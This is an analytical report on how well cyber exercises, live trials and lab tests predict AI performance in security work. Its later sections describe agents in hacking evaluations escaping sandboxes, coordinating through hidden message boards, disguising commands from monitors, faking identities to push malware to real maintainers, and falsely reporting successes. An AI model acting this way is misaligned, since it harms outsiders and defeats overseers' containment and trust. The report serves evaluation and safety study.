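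A CCDCOE representative was also enthusiastic, telling Janes that language models were a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (2026). The official results rank teams, with Latvia and Singapore's joint team first, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026). A team's place depends on its people, preparation and tools together, so the results can't show what the AI contributed or confirm the representative's claim.

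Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise by the same organiser, trains people for offensive operations as well as defence. About 240 people from 40 nations took part in November 2025. *Exercise Crossed Swords*, by Dall and Hladky, who directed the exercise, describes a small AI experiment. Participants planned an operation first without AI and then with openly available language models running on a modest server. The models could search the exercise scenario and NATO's planning rules and doctrine. Humans made the decisions, and experts had to check the output for errors and omissions.

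Dall and Hladky report that the AI produced in seconds what would have taken hours to compile, but they give no scores for the plans. Participants also used the AI only after working through the scenario once, so they would have been faster and probably better at judging a plan even without it. Having half of them start with the AI would have separated its effect from that of practice, with no extra effort.

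A year later, the use of AI had moved from planning to operations. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part in Crossed Swords in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026. They built, deployed and evaluated their own AI agents through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, with an emphasis on human oversight (Fox and Lion, 2026, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*). OpenAI helped, according to Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

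The participants evaluated their agents, so results presumably exist, but the published figures seem to concern attendance and usage. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens a month. That figure covers NATO's work on protecting real networks, and it measures how much NATO uses the models, not whether they help.

Exercise staff should also measure human oversight, because frequent requests for approval can turn it into a formality. They could log how many actions people approved, how long each decision took and how often people refused. Publishing these figures would be valuable even if everything else about the exercise stayed secret.

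### Standoff, where the organiser entered its own product

In October 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies held one of its Standoff exercises, in which teams from banks, government, retail and telecommunications spent eight hours investigating attacks by both people and AI agents. The teams had to reconstruct each attack from entry point to goal and determine whether a human or an AI was behind it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that the company's own product, MaxPatrol O2, investigated incidents alongside human SOC teams for the first time in this format. It gathered evidence, reconstructed attacks and prepared information for a response.

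Positive Technologies published neither a place nor a comparable score for MaxPatrol O2, as Antipov points out, so the exercise does not allow a direct comparison between the automated product and the professional teams. The company designed and scored the exercise and sold the product, so it could decide whether to publish the result after seeing it. That is a good reason to ignore any favourable figure from such an event unless the organiser promised in advance to publish the result.

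Telling human attackers from AI agents is a more promising task. On a live network, defenders seldom find out who or what attacked them, so nobody can check their guesses. At Standoff the organisers knew the sources of the attacks, and they gave a prize to the team that identified them most accurately. They don't appear to have published that team's accuracy. The AI attackers may also have been rather weak. In a related test in September, only 33 of 310 agents completed the whole practice attack.

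### How exercises distort the evidence

Even a full set of scores from these events would be hard to apply to a live network, partly because exercises squeeze weeks of attacks into days. If the 8,000 attacks at Locked Shields were the total for all 16 teams, each team faced about 500, or one every two minutes over two eight-hour days. When attacks are this frequent, a tool that raises too many false alarms looks better than it should.

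Time compression also changes what an attack looks like. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen hospital password once a week for eight weeks. To fit this into a two-day exercise, the red team uses the same password on the same kind of machine, but every two hours. A tool that raises an alarm when an account has two odd logins within 24 hours will catch the intruder almost at once in the exercise but never at the hospital.

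Scripting limits how many attacks a tool can face. Expert red-teamers needed up to 30 person-months to create two attack paths for a three-day Singaporean exercise in 2025, according to *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Even a tool that detected both would have been tested on only two paths. Organisers also hold rehearsals, such as the March run of Locked Shields, which used about 6,000 attacks to check the environment and scenarios before the main event. A developer who took part in both could have tuned a tool to attacks that would be repeated in the main event.

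Tung and colleagues, who work for the Singaporean military, used AI to write attack paths in days instead of months. Their system has full access to the network and tests each attack step separately before combining the steps into a path. Participants rated its attacks about as believable and challenging as those written by experts. Organisers could therefore give every tool a much larger set of attacks. However, the ratings measure trainees' experience, and a scenario can convince trainees without resembling what criminals do. Most exercises don't measure even trainees' experience properly, because their questionnaires are seldom validated.

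Planted flaws and unfamiliar networks put human defenders at a disadvantage. At the national student final, Qweary took control of the central Windows administration within 15 minutes through a widely known flaw that a well-run company would already have fixed. The students had also only just received their network, so they knew less about it than a company's own staff would. An AI team loses less from this, because it would be new to a real company's network too. An exercise may therefore make AI look better against people than it would be against staff defending a network they know. The comparison is fairer for an emergency team that arrives at an unfamiliar network after a break-in, which is the role the teams play at Locked Shields.

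Scores depend on what the organisers choose to count. At Standoff, the team that preserved the most profit for a virtual business won. The judges gave more weight to complete evidence for a leak of personal data, and to speed for disrupted machinery. These choices are sensible, but a tool could rise or fall several places for the same performance if the judges changed the weights. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes scoring as a way to measure and motivate performance, with better cooperation in defence as the ultimate goal. Attackers also do things for fun that no criminal would spend time on. At the student final, some red-teamers filled their opponents' screens with hundreds of mouse pointers.

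Red teams also have reasons to hold back, since defenders would learn little if everything were destroyed in the first hour. Several red-teamers at the student final were also limited by their AI tools, which refused to attack a simulated water treatment plant because the models' safeguards did not treat it as a harmless exercise. A criminal using a downloaded model without safeguards would not have that problem, so the plant's defence may have looked stronger than it was.

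Finally, an exercise usually runs once, with no control group. Locked Shields could include a control group, since its teams defend similar networks against the same attacks. The CCDCOE could give an AI tool to eight randomly chosen teams and compare them with the other eight. But with so few teams, the comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations or larger, enough to lift an average team above roughly 93% of those without the tool. Countries might also object if their teams were randomly denied the tool.

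It would be easier to run the tool beside all 16 teams and hide its alarms from them until the end. Researchers could then compare the alarms with the red team's log to get detection and false-alarm rates for each network. They would not learn how the tool affects people's decisions, and the rates would still come from a compressed, scripted attack.

### What only an exercise brings out

A single run can show that a failure is possible, though not how often it happens. Anthropic's 2025 defence team was never able to log in to one server because it displayed an animated aquarium, and the fish, drawn in text characters, filled the model's working memory. The software then passed a summary of the session to a fresh copy of the model, which lost track of the login attempt. In a qualifying contest, Claude eventually began writing vaguely philosophical reflections instead of defending the network.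 Test designers would be unlikely to anticipate either failure, and the second appeared only because the model had to work for hours.

Agents can also surprise the people running them. At the 2026 final, a red-teamer's agent installed malware on his computer to find out what the malware did. He noticed and laughed about it, but an agent that did the same in a real security operations center could infect the machines it was supposed to protect.

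Exercises are also the only safe way to observe a whole organisation under attack. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an observer of a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks, who said that government ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". An AI tool that detects an attack in one second doesn't help much if two ministries then spend a day deciding who may shut down the affected system. A range without those ministries would record the detection time but not the delay.

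The AI-designed organisations that Sarjakivi and Moilanen compared with real Locked Shields teams have a related weakness in their command structure. More than 93% of the AI's designs had few levels of command, while more than 81% of the human teams put operations leaders between the commander and the squads. This is partly because the AI proposed much smaller teams. But experienced teams had apparently found that someone needs to pass on decisions and settle conflicts, which is hard to learn from written doctrine. Sarjakivi and Moilanen think humans should concentrate on such problems, including slow replies, inaccurate messages and events that nobody can see from the control room.

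Legal questions also become more practical. Crossed Swords 2025 had two cyber headquarters with legal advisers, and participants worked with a digital emblem from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The emblem marks a computer system as protected, much as a red cross on a roof marks a hospital. Dall and Hladky list the emblem separately from their AI experiment and don't mention any AI system having to recognise it.

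The emblem would make a good test for the agents that participants now build. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most of the people who used AI attacked or scanned something off limits, even though they had told the AI the rules at the start. An exercise could place the emblem on a few machines along the easiest route to the target and record whether the agent stops, whether its operator notices, and how long the legal adviser takes to answer.

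## What trials and deployments on live networks show

The organisers of an exercise build the network and know about most of its flaws, which isn't true of a network in real use. Live use can therefore confirm or contradict results from ranges and laboratory experiments. But a live network's operators have to limit the damage a test can do, and those limits also affect the results.

### AI agents against professional testers

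Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university, which contain about 8,000 machines. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of each agent's work. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model splits the job into tasks and starts sub-agents to do them, and a separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it.

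Each valid flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. These are the top three of the 15 scored entries, and all the other AI entries:

| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| 3 | Second-best human | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | – |
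| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | – |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | – |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | – |

Three more agents found nothing. One got stuck early, and the other two, including Claude Code, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as those two and never refused, so whether a model refuses in a test depends partly on the software around it.

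The better version of ARTEMIS came second under a scoring rule that ignores false reports. The ten people submitted 71 reports, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. If the rule had deducted three points for each wrong report, the better version would have come third. These errors would matter to a real client, whose staff would have to investigate each one. Each version also ran only once, so luck may have affected its place.

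In their summary, Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the researcher who watched the agent at all times or the IT employee who monitored the network for problems.

### What the university network added to the laboratory result

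On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as many points as CyAgent, a simpler agent, although it had done hardly better in a laboratory test. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, both using GPT-5, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going. A challenge with one target doesn't test whether an agent can keep finding new places to look among thousands of machines.

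One server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its login page. The human testers gave up on it, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line, set its tool to ignore the problem, and got in. Elsewhere, 80% of the human testers found that they could control Windows machines through a remote-access page that required no password. ARTEMIS, which works badly with graphical pages, missed this serious fault but reported two minor ones in the same product.

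The AI system also falsely reported that it had logged in with default passwords. The servers had returned the code for a successful request because they were sending it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

A range builder could include all of these machines if they thought of them, but the size of a live network is harder to imitate. The ten people found 49 different flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two of them, which suggests that they missed many others. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main weakness was apparently in noticing where to look, which is much easier on a range with 20 machines.

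The trial's defence was less realistic because the IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. As with AISI's Zero Energy range, the scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the attacker could have avoided being caught.

No agent in the university trial left the permitted part of the network, but the AI that worked alone in Yu and colleagues' range trial repeatedly left the part it was permitted to use. The two trials used different agents, models and networks, so this difference doesn't show that AI behaves better on live networks. The models in the university trial are also more than a year old, and the best models now are far more capable.

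### Assistants in working security centres

Most evidence on defensive AI in daily use is about how analysts use it, and much less is about whether it is right. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that about 31% of these queries were about understanding or writing commands and 22% about writing or editing text, and that 41% of the conversations were one-off.

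CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, from the Australian research agency, reports that analysts wanted evidence and context from GPT-4 to support their own decisions. That may be a healthy way to use AI, but GPT-4 had no connection to the company's security systems and the rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so they could hardly have asked it to judge an incident. The analysts were also volunteers who had answered an internal announcement, and a few of them accounted for much of the use. People might rely more on an assistant that reads the alarms itself.

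Microsoft has measured the effect of its own assistant on speed. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), three of its researchers, Bono, Grana and Xu, found that adopting Security Copilot was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve a security incident. The company's laboratory trial with IT administrators had found almost the same figure:

| | Laboratory trial | Live operations |
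|---|---|---|
| Work | Set troubleshooting tasks with simulated data | The organisations' own security incidents |
| What the clock measured | Time spent on the task | Time until the incident was resolved |
| Who had the tool | People chosen at random | Organisations that had decided to adopt it |
| Reduction in time | About 30% | About 30% |

The laboratory result measures time spent working on an incident, while the live result also includes time spent waiting, so their agreement doesn't show that the laboratory predicted live use. Suppose an incident waits nine hours in a queue and then takes an hour of work. Cutting the work by 30% would shorten the total from 10 hours to 9.7, or by only 3%. For a 30% reduction overall, the tool would also have to shorten the queue, or something else would have to improve at the same time. Organisations that buy a new AI product may also be hiring staff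 or replacing old software, and the researchers acknowledge that such factors prevent them from showing that the tool caused the change.

### A real counterpart to the hospitals' tool

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does much of what the imaginary hospitals want. Two of the researchers built it while working for about 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC). It looks up the evidence for an alarm in several systems, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read from the SOC's systems but cannot change anything in them, so a mistake wastes time without disconnecting anyone.

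Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of them, a figure that could easily pass for a measure of accuracy. But they kept its verdict in only 67%, and in about a third of the tickets they deleted the action it had recommended. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| The assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analysts agreed | Analysts changed it |
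|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 to harmless, 2 to malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 to harmless, 1 to uncertain |

The analysts' local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as harmless, 15 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel. It looks suspicious, but students at this university often set one up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up. Scripted users on a range would probably never set up such tunnels, so a range test would not have revealed the problem.

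The assistant also made one clear mistake that an analyst corrected. An alarm included a link to known malware as background information, and the assistant reported that malware as present on the computer.

The first row is more worrying than the other two because analysts accepted every "harmless" verdict. All 38 may have been correct, but in Bono's email trial, people who saw an AI's wrong "not malicious" verdict missed almost half of the attacks. If the analysts here had missed an attack in the same way, the table would look the same. Banstola and colleagues recognise that people influenced by the assistant can't judge its accuracy independently, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. For the hospitals, it would be most useful to have a random sample of the "harmless" tickets rechecked.

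Accuracy was not enough to get analysts to use the assistant. It handled only three tickets in its first four weeks because analysts wanted to repeat its lookups themselves. It handled the other 105 after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The comparison wasn't controlled, but the researchers noticed the change in attitude at once. A range test that scored only the assistant's verdicts would have missed why analysts were reluctant to use it.

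Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket. That figure is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, even though it comes from real work.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and Horstmann, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, who attributed the limits of language models less to the models than to unprepared SOCs and staff who rely on the models too much. The practitioners still wanted to adopt the models and said that competition left them little choice. Commercial pressure may therefore shorten the supervised stage in which a SOC would discover such problems.

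### The US Army's agents

Task Force Lexington, the small US Army group whose AI agents search military networks every day, trains each agent for a job that people already do. The first roles included data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual computers) and exploitation analyst. DefenseScoop reported that by October 2026 the task force had planned a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents.

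A US Army AI agent must get "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before it receives a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*. When an agent makes a mistake, a team of about ten people corrects its approach and retrains it. The standards are like those for soldiers, but passing probably means less for an agent, because a person who passes also brings ordinary judgement that the test doesn't need to check. TechRadar doesn't give the pass mark or say how many agents failed.

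People still make the important decisions. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that in October every agent worked under human supervision and checked in with its human team daily. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Eubank, the commander, said that no agent may accept operational risk by itself.

This supervision may be hard to keep up. Eubank says an agent finished in two days what took a human officer six months, or about 125 working days. Even if checking the work were ten times faster than doing it, a reviewer would need more than 12 days to check what the agent produced in two. The Army would then have to add reviewers, slow the agent down or check only a sample. Eubank's claim doesn't include how many errors the reviewers found, which would help the Army choose.

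Project Griffin, another Army programme, is meant to let agents take defensive actions automatically, such as changing firewalls and patching software. *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (SC Media, 2026) lists a master kill switch, an undo function and an automatic record of actions among the project's requirements. An undo function can restore a firewall rule, but it can't recover working time lost because of the change. The Army has since chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

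Documents obtained by the news site The Intercept show that Army Cyber Command also wants agents it would supervise much less. They concern a different programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, so they are not evidence of how well Task Force Lexington's agents behave. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports that ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly for offensive missions and would find and "neutralize" targets, for instance by disabling them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), the agents would hide, report back as little as possible and erase themselves afterwards.

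Public records support part of this account. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a web page from the centre that runs the programme with the Army. According to the page, the tool must "operate with minimal human oversight". The organisers chose one of 65 proposals on 8 October and had planned a prototype for about 23 November.

An agent like this could not go through Task Force Lexington's gradual process. If it rarely reports back from an enemy's network, nobody can check its work step by step, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from tests beforehand. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that he worries about the route an agent might take. An enemy could be operating through an American water utility's computers, and the agent might take those down too. An agent that did this would still get a perfect score on a range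 that contains only the target's network.

### A spying campaign run largely by AI

Attackers have no reason to wait for good range results before using AI on live networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that a group Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded.

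Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as secret. ARTEMIS similarly reported failed logins as successful. On a range, a false claim matters little to an attacker because the scoring software checks whether the agent reached the goal. In a real operation, somebody has to check every claimed success, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

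Range results from a few months later would have understated the threat. Claude Opus 4.6, released after the campaign, failed all ten of its attempts to complete AISI's range The Last Ones, but an older Claude model had already helped break into real organisations. Humans helped that model at the hardest moments, and the attackers could steal useful data without taking over a whole network. They could also choose among many targets. If an attack has a 5% chance of success against each of 30 organisations, and the results are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

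Anthropic's report is evidence from one company about its own product. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but it saw less of what happened inside the victims' networks. It also published no technical traces that other defenders could use to confirm the account. The general picture is plausible, but the 80–90% figure is only an estimate.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

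The Patriot air-defence system had been through years of tests and exercises before the 2003 Iraq war. Its software did much of the target identification, and its crews had learned to react quickly and trust it. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

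In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Patriot had engaged only nine enemy missiles. It had also engaged two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 flights. Because of the base-rate problem, even that low rate meant that nearly one in five of these engagements was against its own side. A test that consisted mainly of incoming missiles could not have shown this, however accurately it reproduced them.

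The crews' training made the problem worse because it taught them to trust the software and fire early, which is sensible when many missiles are arriving and there is little time to decide. In Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly, and the crews needed to doubt the system more often. Analysts who come to rely on an alarm tool during a busy exercise might make the opposite mistake at work, and assume that nothing is wrong when the tool raises no alarm.

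The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. In *Machine Failing* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that military accidents like these often stem from how armed forces bought and developed the software, sometimes decades earlier, as well as from how the unit in the field behaved. He thinks developers need feedback from a system's future users while there is still time to change it. Task Force Lexington has an advantage here because the people who check its agents' work can send the agents back for retraining straight away.

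## Incidents in which test activity reached the live internet

A range protects people outside it only while it is separate from their networks. In July and August 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations. These accidents harmed outsiders, but they are also unusual evidence about what a range test measures.

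### AISI's comparison of two ranges

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which researchers compared a new range with an existing one. They deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters with which developers normally block dangerous cyber work. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
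|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a difference this large between the first two models only about 2% of the time, but they were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The table therefore shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but it's a poor guide to how often it would.

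In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project whose maintainers were not involved in the test. It invented several people to vouch for the code and wrote to the maintainers under false names. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that when a member of the public identified the malware, the agent called it an accident and arranged more fake endorsements. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

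AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but some agents with correct instructions acted the same way. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some that were off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet.

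Nobody was monitoring the runs with purpose-built tools, either. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and its staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. They will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. The Record reports that AISI had begun scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour. AISI planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but the two were still discussing its scope in August. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December.

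### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was larger and started in tests that were meant to be sealed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI connected them to an internal service that supplied it and could reach the internet. In May, agents in training found ways to use the service to leave each other messages and get online.

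An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. They repaired the service and resumed testing. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an unreleased research model. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in exploiting software flaws. Of those tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount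 of private data.

OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI mainly emphasizes that agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the scoring software to check whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

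This makes the scores less reliable. An agent could pass a task meant to test whether it could exploit a particular flaw without exploiting that flaw, and agents that shared discoveries were no longer separate attempts. The logs were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though only on a small scale.

METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

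### OpenAI's pauses and new containment rules

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. It separated risky work more strictly from the internet. It also extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning to all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

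The new arrangements lasted just over three weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier upgrades had not been enough.

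OpenAI paused training again and said it expected further pauses as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, the company announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that the company's strongest models constantly try to find holes in the containment.

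Those attempts are a red-team exercise and have the same limits as any other. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July too, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

### Whether permissive settings caused the behaviour

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks on real targets in AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given that the testers had left internet access open and turned the filters off. The security expert Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

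After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT users get. Testing a model in one configuration can therefore give a badly wrong idea of how the same model behaves in another. If the hospitals bought an AI agent, they would need test results for the exact configuration they planned to run, including its filters and instructions.

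The settings can't fully explain the behaviour, because the five other models AISI tested made no unsanctioned moves in 44 runs, and Mythos 5 made none in 34 of its 43. The weaker models may have lacked the skill rather than the inclination, which would fit OpenAI's explanation that the settings became dangerous when combined with more capable models. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour but says it had not expected such serious deception, which nobody had asked for.

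Schneier's point about loopholes fairly describes the prompt, but it is not very reassuring about the agents. A human tester with permission to attack three simulated networks would know, without a written rule, not to deceive strangers on the internet. The hospitals couldn't list everything an agent must not do, and a forgotten rule would matter much more on a live network than on a range.

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the models, though some commentators wondered whether they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has no model to sell and criticises its own decisions in its report, and outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

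### Realism and containment

Irregular, which runs tests for several AI developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that test scenarios are less realistic without internet access. If an agent fails only because it is offline, a developer could release a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests. Cutting the connection makes the test safer for outsiders but worse at predicting what criminals could do with the model.

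As a compromise, OpenAI blocked direct internet access but let its agents install software through a shared service, which they used to get out of the test environment. AISI's plan for finely controlled access is another compromise. Testers could also copy the websites an agent is likely to need into a simulated internet, as a cyber arena does. That would be safer, but the agent could find only what the builders had thought to copy. If it tried to deceive a simulated project maintainer, testers would at least learn about the behaviour before a real maintainer encountered it.

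Realistic details can cause accidents. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. Staff had checked the name but missed the match. The scenario was also connected to the internet by mistake, and a few agents attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

Monitoring these tests is difficult because nearly everything an agent does on a range looks like an attack. Irregular found that ordinary security tools flag most permitted actions, which makes the few forbidden ones hard to find among the alarms. This is close to the base-rate problem that Axelsson described, except that the common events here are harmless, permitted attacks. On a sealed range, staff can ignore what an agent is doing and raise an alarm whenever anything leaves the network. Once they allow some internet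 access, they have to judge whether each connection is legitimate.

The accidents also tested the models' hacking ability on live systems. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations with basic methods such as trying weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed. AISI's older ranges had no human defenders, which makes them easier than many real networks, but apparently not easier than these three. Irregular says its accidental target lacked several common protections and would have been easy for most leading models. The successes are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would do against a well-run company, although the Hugging Face attack suggests that large groups of agents can break into harder targets.

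### What the agents believed about their surroundings

In the case of the duplicated name, the agents had some reason to think that the real website was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the access on. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which this led to an attack on a real organisation. The models reacted in different ways once they saw signs that the targets were real:

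| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Recognised a real company, but in two runs decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5, one run | Suspected the internet was real, then talked itself out of it, partly because the date on the systems was 2026 | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems |
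| Unreleased research model, one run | Took real systems for simulated ones until one had no possible link to the exercise | Stopped, after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one company |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure in running the test than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were trying to do their assigned task. It is cautiously encouraged that the newest model stopped, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, also in an evaluation built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

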